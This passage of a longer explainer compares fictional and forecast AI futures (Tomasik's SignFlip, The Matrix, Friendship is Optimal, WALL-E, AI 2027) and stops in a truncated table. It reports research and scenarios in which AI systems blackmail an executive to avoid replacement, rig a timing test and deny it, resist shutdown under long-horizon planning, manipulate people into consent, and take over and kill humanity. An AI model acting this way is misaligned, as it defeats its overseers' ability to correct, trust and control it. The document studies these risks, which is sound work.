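In the simplest version of the humanoids' formula, a town's score is minus the number of injuries. If a programmer drops the minus sign, a machine built to prevent injuries will try to cause them. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes an extreme case he calls SignFlip. An AI contains a perfect representation of human values, and its makers tell it to maximise them. But an error reverses the sign, and the AI spreads through the galaxies making everything as bad as it can by human standards. Unlike AM, it feels no hatred and would aim for as many victims as possible.

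Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with stray hardware faults, and independent teams could each specify the goal and compare results. But people make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email was illegitimate and typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. In 2019 a sign error at OpenAI reversed the reward for an early language model, GPT-2, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters were marking down. Reversing the reward alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed a second term that normally kept the text fluent. The accident did little harm because the model could only write, but it makes it harder to assume that a reversed system would fail to work.

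Tomasik's only figure for SignFlip is an illustration. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then remove at most that millionth. If it also created a more than one-in-a-million chance of a reversal that produced the maximum, it would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no overall opinion on whether its conclusion holds. The calculation doesn't include an estimate of how likely a reversal is. He also doubts that near misses like this one are clearly worse than an AI with no interest in human values, since that AI would have no inhibition against simulating people in agony if that were useful.

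Yudkowsky thinks fates worse than death are narrow targets, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill us rather than torment us, but he recommends avoiding even tiny probabilities of them. He considers a decoy, in which designers give the AI one more thing to hate, such as a slip of paper bearing a certain meaningless code, and rank it as worse than any torment. If the AI's values were then reversed, it would fill the universe with slips of paper. But the original AI would notice that nobody would ever make such slips if its own values did not mention them, and it would leave the entry out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky prefers that an early advanced AI not contain a full account of human values. If its training examples labeled both death and every fate worse than death "bad", a reversed version could not tell which outcomes were worse than killing everyone.

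### Malicious operators

An AI could also torment people because someone told it to. Baumann mentions a malevolent totalitarian dictator as a common s-risk scenario. In that scenario the AI would only have to obey, without any strange goal of its own, so research that makes AI follow its operator's instructions more reliably would not help.

Tomasik finds it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as is physically possible, and thinks basic human instincts guard against the very worst. But he adds that vengeful impulses are common even among people with liberal values, and that many Christians and Muslims have accepted eternal torture as just. What most people want matters less if one person controls the system. This route rests on the least speculative motive, since people have already tortured others out of cruelty or revenge. Unlike past torturers, this one would have guards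 who never refused an order and victims who could not die.

None of these writers gives a probability for deliberate torment by AI. Baumann argues that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one occurs may not be negligible even if each is very unlikely. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, rank s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Their claim covers s-risks of every kind, so it gives little indication of how likely the deliberate ones are.

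### Does the story teach people to expect malice?

People often complain that Ellison's story leads readers to expect AI to hate them. AM does hate humans, and many readers could reject AM as a character but still come away thinking that powerful machines would resent their makers. The persuasion experiments described earlier did not test this, because they used other stories. Ellison seems to have intended a different lesson. The Bedlam Files quotes him, without giving a source, as saying that the story opposes humans' misuse of technology, not technology itself. People built AM to kill and gave it the data it used to do so.

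Defenders of the story reply that it made outcomes worse than death possible to discuss. Yudkowsky's page offers some evidence for this, since citing the title spares him a long description. He also argues that such an outcome would require an AI to seek out a very particular kind of future, so using the story as shorthand did not lead him to think malice was likely. But Baumann and Tomasik explain the same kind of danger without the story, using factory farming as a real case of suffering on an enormous scale. The story probably does more to change how bad survival could seem than to show that anyone should expect such an outcome.

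AM's malice matters most when people decide what to do about AI risk. If machines hated us for trapping them, as AM does, the remedy might be to treat them better or not to make them conscious. Neither would fix a dropped minus sign in an AI's objective, stop a dictator, or make an AI less willing to use torment as a bargaining tool.

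## Would machines have a use for captive people, as in The Matrix?

The machines in *The Matrix* keep people alive as a source of power, whereas the humanoids want to protect people and AM wants to torment them.

In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus, who leads a small band of rebels, explains to Neo, a programmer he has just freed, why the machines keep people captive. He admits that the rebels have only fragments of the history. He says that early in the twenty-first century people created an artificial intelligence, which produced a race of machines. The two sides went to war, and nobody remembers who struck first. People blackened the sky because the machines ran on solar power, so the machines turned to the human body for energy instead. They now grow people in endless fields of pods and feed the liquefied dead to the living.

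Cables connect each captive's brain to the Matrix, a shared simulation of the world in 1999 that is meant to control them. The real year is closer to 2199. Morpheus warns Neo that most captives are not ready to leave and that many would fight to protect the system.

Agent Smith, a program that hunts rebels inside the Matrix, says the machines designed their first simulation to be a perfect world where nobody suffered. People would not accept it, and "entire crops were lost." Some of his colleagues blamed the programming. Smith thinks human beings define their reality through misery, but he also calls them a virus, so he is not a neutral judge. The machines then built a duller world that people would believe in. Unlike the humanoids, who operated on unhappy captives, these machines changed the surroundings and left the captives' minds mostly alone.

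### The energy balance

Morpheus says that a body gives off over 25,000 BTUs of heat. A BTU (British thermal unit) measures an amount of energy, so the figure means little unless he also says how long the body takes. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and neither gains nor loses weight gives off all of that energy again, nearly all of it as heat:

2,000 kcal × 4,184 joules per kcal ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 97 watts

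A captive's body would give off about 100 watts of heat, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. At that rate, it would take just over three days to produce the 25,000 BTUs that Morpheus cites. He also compares the body to a 120-volt battery, but voltage alone doesn't determine how much power a source can supply.

All 97 watts come from the food, so the machines can't get more out of a captive than they put in. They also lose most of it if they want electricity. Suppose the surroundings are at freezing point, or 273 kelvin, and the body is at 310 kelvin. Even a perfect engine running on that difference could convert only

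1 − 273 ÷ 310 ≈ 12 percent

of the heat, which is less than 12 watts per captive. Burning the same food in a power station that was 40 percent efficient would yield about 39 watts.

Growing food under a black sky would take far more energy than the food contains. If crops grown under lamps turned 2 percent of the light into food energy, a good rate for a field crop, each captive would need about 4,800 watts of light. Feeding the dead to the living would barely help. The archaeologist James Cole estimated in 2017 that a man's body contains about 126,000 kilocalories, which would feed one captive for two months, or about a quarter of one percent of a 70-year life.

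Morpheus mentions that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", but machines with working fusion reactors could just use the electricity from those, as a passage on the screenwriter John August's website points out. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, adds that cows would be a better choice than people, since they eat plants and don't rebel.

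Morpheus might be wrong, which Game Rant considers the most reasonable explanation. The later films make this harder to believe. *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of animated shorts, describes the human body as a "readily available power supply", in a line quoted by Syfy. According to Screen Rant, the plot of *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) depends on a power shortage among the machines after people become free to leave.

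### Brains as processors

Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" gives the machines a better reason for keeping people captive. Gaiman wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script, according to Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. In his version the machines use people's brains for computing, as "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" (quoted in *Matrix Comics*, a fan page by Matrix Resolutions). They also wake the narrator, an unusually tall man, and send him to fight an alien attacker on a mission from which he can't return.

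There is little evidence for many fans' belief that the Wachowskis' own script used brains as processors until the studio decided audiences would not understand. Slaughterfree America's *Animals in The Matrix* reports a search that found no proof, and Wheeler calls the story a persistent rumour. According to Screen Rant, the Wachowskis say in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", but they don't say what it was, and they never confirmed Gaiman's version. Lana Wachowski told American Cinematographer that people found the script "too complicated and too dense", which could refer to almost anything in it. Gaiman may have found the processors in the draft he read, or invented them because the batteries bothered him too.

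Using captives' brains as computers is harder to dismiss than using their bodies as batteries, because the brain is a very efficient computer. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching a brain would probably take no more than about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, with plausible figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second and uses up to 700 watts. A captive uses 97 watts, so if Carlsmith's middle figure is right, a captive could do the same work with about a seventh of the energy.

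However, the machines would have to turn electricity into food for the captive. With lamp-grown crops, a captive would need 4,800 watts, about seven times as much as the chip. The two would need equal power if the machines could turn 14 percent of their electricity into food energy, perhaps with microbes instead of crops. Carlsmith's range is so wide that it could shift the comparison a hundredfold either way.

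The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled every two or three years while brains have stayed the same, so a seven-to-one advantage for brains would last less than a decade, and the film takes place two centuries from now. A human brain also takes about twenty years to grow, can't run a program written for something else, and sends signals at most a few hundred times a second. The brains in the film are already busy living through a simulated 1999, so the machines would have to spend computing power on that simulation to use whatever capacity was left over.

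A machine that used human neurons would have little reason to keep the rest of the person. The mailing-list post *Re: Matrix Shmatrix* describes Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, in which AIs secretly use the brains of people who walk through teleportation doorways. One faction of AIs finds people too unpredictable, so it develops a parasite that gradually takes away their minds and leaves their brains running. Human neurons can also be grown without a body. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs launched a computer that contains about 800,000 human neurons grown in a laboratory.

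### How long would machines need people?

A person asleep in a pod could do little except supply power or processing. Today's AI systems depend on people for other work, such as mining copper, building power stations and repairing the equipment in chip factories. Workers have to be awake to do this, and much of it requires skill and some goodwill. An AI that took over while it still relied on this work would have good reason to keep people alive, but it would probably pay, deceive or threaten them and leave them where they were. Human usefulness is therefore a better reason to expect a takeover that looks like ordinary employment than one that looks like *The Matrix*.

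In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people, reached when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without them. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. Until then, AIs that killed every human would also destroy themselves.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI might never happen. They discuss the shortcomings of humanoid robots, and also tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but can't easily write down. If a lot of chipmaking depends on such knowledge, even a very intelligent AI would need the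 workers who have it, at least until it had watched them for long enough or found another way to make chips.

Machines would also take time to become self-sufficient because somebody has to build the robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and a second in which robots run the factories. Suppose that, to do without people, machines need a hundred times as many robots as they have when the second stage begins, which is between six and seven doublings. If the number of robots doubles every year, people remain necessary for almost seven more years, and if it doubles every three years, for about twenty. These inputs are invented, but a gap ten times larger would add only a little over three doublings, so the speed at which robots can build more robots matters much more than the size of the starting gap.

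Being needed would not protect everyone. The machines would need miners, engineers and farmers to feed them both, but this would give the machines no reason to look after people who can't work. It would also give them a reason to keep only as many workers as the job requires.

Machines could also stop keeping people alive while their work was still useful. Suppose a worker needs 4 units of energy and produces 10 units of goods, while a robot produces 8 with the same amount of energy. If energy is scarce, the machines get more by spending it on the worker. Once an improved robot produces 12, they get more by spending it on the robot, even though the worker is as productive as before. Under the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything, because each side can specialise, but the weaker side won't necessarily earn enough to live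 on.

Horses went through something like this. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors and lorries replaced them. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they bred fewer and sent many to slaughter. Americans now keep most of their horses for riding and sport, because they enjoy having them.

The machines would likewise need some other reason to keep captives who were no longer useful. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the AIs have no such reason. They wait until their robots can run the economy and then kill almost everyone. Wheeler's essay, by contrast, suggests that the machines in *The Matrix* could run their whole society on fusion, but their law requires them to delete anything without a purpose. In his account, some machines want to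 exterminate people and others want to save them, so they agree to call people a power source. If Wheeler is right, the power plant is an excuse, and people are alive because some of the machines want them to live.

### Would people choose to leave?

The rebels in the film assume that anyone who learned the truth would want to leave the simulation. One of them, Cypher, disagrees. After nine years on a cold ship, eating the same tasteless food every day, he offers to betray Morpheus if the machines will put him back, rich and remembering nothing. The film treats him as a villain, but his preference may be quite common.

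In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and he concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that a man in sunglasses called Mr. Smith comes to the door and tells them they have been living in such a machine. Smith says that they "were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in McConnell Center, 2022). They can return to their real lives, or they can stay and he will erase their memory of the conversation.

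De Brigard gave students one of three versions, which differed in what Smith says about their real lives:

| What Smith says about real life | Chose to leave | Chose to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| You are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

These percentages fit three groups of 24, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is one student. The samples are far too small to show whether the promise of wealth affected the choice. The prison did affect it, since only about 3 of 24 students chose prison over the simulation. In another version, Smith says only that life outside is not at all like the life they know, and 59 percent stayed.

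If people cared above all about living in the real world, most of De Brigard's students would have chosen to leave the machine for Monaco. De Brigard attributes their choices to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. On his account, Nozick's readers refuse to enter the machine, and many of De Brigard's students decline to leave it, because the alternative is unfamiliar. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard returned to the scenario and also pointed to risk aversion.

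In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith criticised the small samples and noted that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know. A student might stay for a sister or a friend and still care a great deal about reality. Smith's own experiments suggested that concern about losing people accounts for a considerable part of the apparent status quo bias.

Later experiments mostly varied the design. Dan Weijers, another philosopher, found that 84 percent of people rejected a machine life for themselves in a version of Nozick's scenario. He then asked about a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. This time 55 percent thought the machine would be the better choice for him. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 29 percent of people said they would enter the machine, but 53 percent accepted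 when offered a pill with similar effects instead. So people's answers depend a lot on how strange the arrangement is and who has to live with it, but at least a sizeable minority chose reality in every version except De Brigard's prison.

These experiments measure how bad a simulated life seems compared with the alternative, not how likely machines are to keep people in one. They are also an imperfect guide to how bad the film's version would be. A post on the philosophy blog Hands and Cities separates several things that experience-machine stories often run together, including whether other conscious people share the simulation, how mistaken its inhabitants are about the real world, and whether they know where they are. People in the Matrix have real company, which removes one of the worst features of Nozick's tank, but they are wrong about almost everything outside it. De Brigard also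 asked his students to imagine that they were in the simulation by accident and could go home, not that a machine had grown them for fuel and might kill them if it found a better source.

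## What does "Friendship is Optimal" add, and why do some readers want its ending?

The machine in "Friendship is Optimal" keeps people because its objective is to give them what they value, and it has no use for them as fuel or workers. Most of them are delighted with the result. Of the four main stories, Iceman's is the only one in which nearly everyone asks to enter custody.

In *Friendship is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio named Hofvarpnir to make an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Hanna, who runs the studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds an AI called CelestAI to play the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. CelestAI's only objective is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". These values include anything a person cares about, so CelestAI doesn't keep people in a state of constant pleasure.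 David, one of the first players, enjoys intellectual puzzles, so his part of the game is full of them. It also has a pony who likes his company.

CelestAI becomes a superintelligence and works out how to copy a person's mind into a computer, a process called uploading that destroys the original brain. The person then lives as a pony in Equestria, the country in the cartoon, without ageing or illness, for as long as CelestAI can keep the computers running.

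### How CelestAI keeps its rules

Hanna barred CelestAI from uploading people without their consent, and CelestAI never does. TV Tropes, a fan wiki about storytelling devices, sums this up as "it will be completely consensual". Hanna also gave CelestAI a fixed definition of "human", which determines whose values it satisfies.

The consent rule applies only at the moment of uploading and does not limit how CelestAI gets a person to say yes. CelestAI understands psychology better than any human, and it gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events that will change a particular person's mind, as it does with Hanna's colleague Lars. A TV Tropes contributor points out that CelestAI will keep asking after a refusal, and that a yes blurted out in anger or frustration counts.

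Under those conditions a consent rule protects people much less than it seems to. Suppose a determined holdout has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any particular day. The chance of holding out for ten years is then

0.999^3,650 ≈ 2.6 percent

The numbers are invented, and some real people would never agree. But CelestAI can also raise the daily chance that someone agrees, and so does everyone who uploads, because the people left behind lose their friends and the workers who kept the power on. TV Tropes contributors wonder what it was like for those who stayed as civilisation slowly collapsed around them. In *Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan author, Defoloce, CelestAI recruits a former soldier, who resists uploading, to help it reach people who have become willing, according to TV Tropes.

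The psychics in the sequel to "With Folded Hands" wanted a clause that would stop the humanoids from restraining a man against his will. CelestAI could obey that clause without changing anything it does. A rule that protected people from a persuader this skilled would have to limit persuasion too, perhaps by making a refusal binding for several years, or by requiring advice from someone the machine hadn't chosen. Those limits would be hard to write because ordinary salesmen also ask more than once and choose when to ask.

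The definition of "human" causes a different problem. CelestAI can satisfy more values for longer with more computers, so it turns the Earth and then other planets into computing hardware. Its objective protects a forest only if some human values it, and CelestAI can give that person a simulated forest instead. Some of the planets have intelligent inhabitants, but they don't fit the definition, so CelestAI uses them as raw material.

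Hanna could hardly have avoided defining whom CelestAI should serve. If she had left the definition vague, it might have satisfied something easier to please than a human being. Her mistake was to give it no rule about how to treat anyone outside that definition.

Uploaded people live mostly among ponies that CelestAI creates to suit them. According to TV Tropes, these ponies count as equal in value to humans, but exist only to satisfy an uploaded person's values and are designed to be perfectly happy with that. In a follow-up by another writer, Jenniverse's *Friendship Is Optimal*, CelestAI holds more than a hundred billion minds, most of them its own creations. Even if all eight billion people now alive had uploaded, created minds would outnumber them by more than eleven to one. Unlike the captives in *The Matrix*, who have one another for company, an uploaded person may seldom meet anyone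 else from Earth.

### Two other near successes

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. Its machine, Prime Intellect, obeys Asimov's three laws. It discovers that the physical effect its processors rely on also lets it rearrange matter at a distance. It heals Caroline, a dying woman of 106, and makes her young again. Because the First Law forbids it to let people come to harm, it abolishes death, illness and want for everybody. It replaces the physical universe with a simulation that is easier to run, and wipes out alien life because it might threaten humans.

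Prime Intellect is far more generous than the humanoids. It can undo any injury, so it has no reason to confiscate an archery set. It gives people almost anything they ask for, but it won't let them die. Caroline becomes famous as one of the Death Jockeys, who compete to die in the most inventive ways, and Prime Intellect revives them every time. They want something to be at stake, which is impossible while the machine won't let anyone lose anything for good. Caroline eventually confronts Lawrence, the programmer who built Prime Intellect, and the machine breaks down when it can't reconcile what it has done with its laws. The two of them wake on an Earth without other people or technology and start again.

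In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a married man named Stephen wakes on Mars beside a beautiful stranger, and a wrinkled figure who speaks for an AI explains why he is there. The AI's maker had thought about how a wish-granting machine might go wrong and gave it many precautions. Nobody falls ill or grows old any more. But the AI has concluded that men and women don't make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose could. It has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus and given both such partners, so Stephen has lost his wife. One precaution makes the AI shut down once enough people wish it dead. It expects that to happen soon, but shutting down won't return anyone home.

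All three machines have objectives that refer to living people and cover most of what matters to them. People survive in good health, with more of what they want than before. The failures are small by comparison. CelestAI has to use ponies because a toy company was paying, Prime Intellect makes no allowance for people who would choose to run a real risk, and Yudkowsky's AI has no rule against separating people from those they love. A machine whose objective didn't mention people would have had no such reason to keep them alive.

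That makes these futures unusual among the ways an AI takeover could go wrong. In the comments on his story, Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably press a button that swapped the present world for Stephen's, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to work on a better AI. But he didn't consider the scenario likely, and thought that most programmers who made such mistakes would get everyone killed. A member of the forum for the Eldraeverse, another science fiction setting, makes a similar point in a post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, writing that Iceman's humanity got "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with everyone else who might tinker with such machines. A nearly right objective also isn't always kind, since Tomasik's reversed sign is a tiny error in an otherwise perfect account of human values.

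### Utopia or horror

Readers disagree about whether "Friendship is Optimal" ends happily. *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, describes them as evenly split between seeing a utopia and seeing a horrifying dystopia. It gives a typical reaction as the story's world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". This is Gwern's impression, and he didn't count readers. TV Tropes contributors list the story under "Misaimed Fandom" because some readers had to be told it was cosmic horror.

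Readers may disagree about the ending largely because they compare it with different things. Suppose someone rates human extinction at 0, the present world at 50, life in Equestria at 80, and the best future a well-designed AI could bring about at 100. This person can consistently say that Hanna's design left humanity 20 points short of the best future and that they would upload tomorrow. A reader who also counts the harm to aliens might rate the ending well below 0, since humanity would not have harmed them if it had died out before building CelestAI.

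Other readers object to things that no measure of satisfaction would detect. Hanna uploads too, and becomes the cartoon's Princess Luna. A TV Tropes contributor remarks that by the end one of her strongest values is not having made a terrible mistake, which CelestAI can easily satisfy. CelestAI could show her that she was right or keep her from finding out that she was wrong, and she would feel the same either way. Readers of *The Humanoids* face the same difficulty.

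The AI writer and programmer John David Pressman makes a stronger claim in his 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom". He calls the story nominally horror, but says its main effect on readers is to make them want pony heaven, or to want to merge with Prime Intellect. If so, the story makes custody seem better, the opposite of Ellison's effect. Pressman knows the online community in which these stories circulated, but he is reporting what he observed and didn't measure the effect. He was also more likely to hear from readers who liked the story, since those who hated it had less reason to keep discussing it.

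Pressman's explanation is at least plausible. He thinks a wish to defeat death drives this community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. To someone with that wish, Equestria offers an enormous benefit, and turning into a pony is a minor drawback. Pressman also thinks the story deals with a problem that most utopias ignore. People might be miserable living beside a superintelligence that was better than them at everything, even if it was kind. CelestAI gives each person a new circle of friends in which they matter, and Pressman suspects that most people would forget who had arranged it.

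He also argues that the story encourages the view that the future can only be heaven or hell, which he traces to Iceman, Yudkowsky's essays and Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". On this view, companies, states and machines that compete hard enough will give up anything that doesn't help them win, including looking after people once people are no longer useful. Only a single AI that outgrew all its rivals could stop this. Everything would then depend on that AI's objective, so people would get either something like Equestria or nothing at all.

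Pressman doubts the step about a single AI because progress has turned out to depend mostly on computing power, which many organisations can buy, and much less on one team having a brilliant idea. He therefore takes seriously several futures between heaven and hell, including one in which people receive an income from machines that is barely enough to live on. The story doesn't sort futures neatly into heaven and hell either, since, as he notes, its ending is both at once. But CelestAI outgrows every rival, including other attempts to build a powerful AI, which makes the step he doubts easy to picture.

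### Iceman's second thoughts

In a 2023 post titled *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, eleven years after the story appeared, Iceman wrote that he was still proud of it but thought it was a product of its time. When he wrote the story, theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, pictured an advanced AI as an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent chooses whatever it expects to lead to the highest number. CelestAI fits that description, but Iceman wrote that "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" Neither AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, nor the language model GPT has a utility function in MIRI's sense. He argued that GPT-4 can describe human values well because it learned from human writing.

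Iceman was right that nobody wrote GPT-4's values down as a formula. This undermines his story less than he suggested, because CelestAI also understands human values, and better than any person does. *alignment is proven tractable*, a similarly optimistic post, distinguishes loading values into a system from making sure that nothing overrides them and that they remain stable over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. GPT-4's answers are mainly evidence that loading values is easier than theorists expected.

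Iceman also wrote that nobody gives an AI a goal like "Satisfy Values Through Friendship And Ponies" and then watches it extrapolate that goal in ways they would disagree with. Developers now routinely do the first half of this when they give language models instructions in ordinary sentences. Some of these instructions serve a client, as the ponies served Hasbro. For example, a shop's AI assistant may have to help customers only by recommending the shop's own products. Such a model doesn't reorganise customers' lives around the shop, and Iceman could fairly reply that this fits his claim.

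Less formal evidence also supports him. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* lists differences from humans that its writer might have expected to find in language models but hasn't seen so far, including a central utility function and difficulty paraphrasing human ethical concepts. These are one person's impressions, though they come from watching the models closely.

Pressman calls Iceman's retraction premature. He accepts that language models pick up human concepts, and he puts the chance of an AI that turns everything into something like paperclips below 1 percent. But he argues that a system that plans far ahead has reason to protect its goals and prevent its own shutdown, because otherwise it would never reach the later steps of its plans.

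Suppose an agent earns one point for every day it runs. Its operators intend to switch it off after day 5, and it would lose 3 points by preventing them. If it plans 7 days ahead, accepting the shutdown earns 5 points and resisting earns 7 − 3 = 4, so it accepts. If it plans 30 days ahead, accepting still earns 5 but resisting earns 27, so it resists. The agent has the same goal and understands its operators equally well in both cases. Pressman thinks a language model could come to resemble CelestAI in this respect, without anyone writing it a utility function, if its developers trained it to plan far enough ahead.

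Developers have since built agents out of language models, and experiments with them partly support each side. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the main version, a model had a goal in plain English, such as promoting American industry, and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Some models reasoned in writing that they couldn't pursue their goal if he replaced them. This behavior is close to what Iceman thought no existing system would do, although the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

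Coding assistants that tamper with tests support Iceman's view that AI can understand what people intend, but they also support his critics' view that it may not act accordingly. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had rigged the timer on a program it was supposed to speed up. When asked ten times whether the user had intended this, o3 said no every time.

The evidence that AI models have utility functions is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models made choices that fitted a utility function better, and they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Nobody had designed the models to have a utility function. However, Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that such preferences can change a good deal with the format of the question, for instance when a model is allowed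 to answer that it has no preference.

CelestAI would need to pursue one objective steadily for centuries. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly and measured how much of their error was consistent from one attempt to the next. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make consistent errors. The longer the models reasoned, the more their errors varied. The agents of 2025 and 2026 sometimes protect a goal, as Pressman expects, but longer tasks have not yet made them the steady, far-sighted planners his argument requires.

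## Which ways of surviving do the stories show, and which do they leave out?

*WALL-E* adds to the four main stories a machine that obeys an outdated order. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels add machines that let people leave, and the "race" ending of *AI 2027* adds machines that kill everyone after a period of comfort.

### WALL-E and the Culture

In Andrew Stanton's animated film *WALL-E* (2008), people left a rubbish-covered Earth 700 years ago, expecting to be away for five years. The clean-up went badly, and the head of the company in charge secretly ordered the ships' autopilots to take control and never go home. On the starship *Axiom*, the descendants of those people ride in floating chairs, drink their meals and talk through screens while robots do the work, and they can barely stand. When a robot brings back a living plant, which shows that Earth can support life again, the ship's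 autopilot, AUTO, tries to get rid of it and confines the captain to his quarters. The captain struggles to his feet and switches AUTO off.

AUTO has nothing against the passengers. It is following an order that made sense when a human gave it but didn't include a condition for when to stop. The passengers get out because AUTO, unlike the humanoids' central brain, has a switch that a person can reach.

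Banks published the Culture books between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a society of trillions of people who don't need money or jobs. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its starships and artificial worlds. The Minds usually leave people alone, although a drone follows a murderer around to prevent another killing. They also manipulate people when they think it worthwhile. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game-player, which helps push him into a mission against a cruel empire.

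People can leave the Culture, so it isn't strictly machine custody. In *The State of the Art*, one of its citizens visits Earth in 1977 and decides to stay. But nobody could take power from the Minds against their will, and people's freedom depends on the Minds continuing to allow it. Horza, the main character of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies largely because he can't accept a society run by machines.

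### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, and they say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. After finishing the "race" ending, they wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from the same point.

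In the race ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that is secretly misaligned. Its training gave it drives to do impressive research and gain knowledge and power. A committee sees warning signs but votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and generals through ordinary but extremely skilled lobbying. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control of their future.

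Life then improves for most people. They lose their jobs but receive a luxurious basic income, and most diseases become curable. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, but the countries believe its goal is for both of them to flourish. Everybody knows that the machines could overpower them, and the few who are unhappy can do little except complain online. This period of machine custody lasts about two and a half years.

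In *AI 2027*, the robots' factories have filled the land set aside for them by early 2030. An AI called Consensus-1 expands around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and submarines. No ordinary human is left alive, although some people remember the AIs killing only most of humanity.

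Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". In a note, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say this arguably means only a few people died, then repeat the word "arguably". Whether the victims survive depends on whether a scan preserves a person and whether anyone ever runs it. By 2035 nobody has, and laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. The machines have also engineered human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in imitation offices, look at reports of what is going on and excitedly approve of it all.

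The creatures are there because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Agent-4's training had rewarded it for work that impressed human overseers, so it could plausibly come to want approval for its own sake. People's approval is hard to win, and a machine that wants approval doesn't need people if it can breed something that always approves. The cleaning robot that covers its own camera is taking a similar shortcut. An AI could therefore value something about human beings and still have no reason to keep them.

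Kokotajlo later qualified the forecast, telling the columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) that it was a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, and that he already expected events to run about a year later. A note the authors added in November 2025 explains that when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. That July, Kokotajlo had also said that the killing would probably be messier than the scenario makes it.

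### The seven works compared

| Work | Why machines keep people | How many survive | What people may do | Can they leave? | What would end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | To guard them from harm | Nearly everyone | Safe pastimes, under supervision | No | A change to the central brain, which the humanoids prevent |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | To punish them | Five, later one | Whatever AM allows | Four escape by dying | Presumably only AM's own breakdown |
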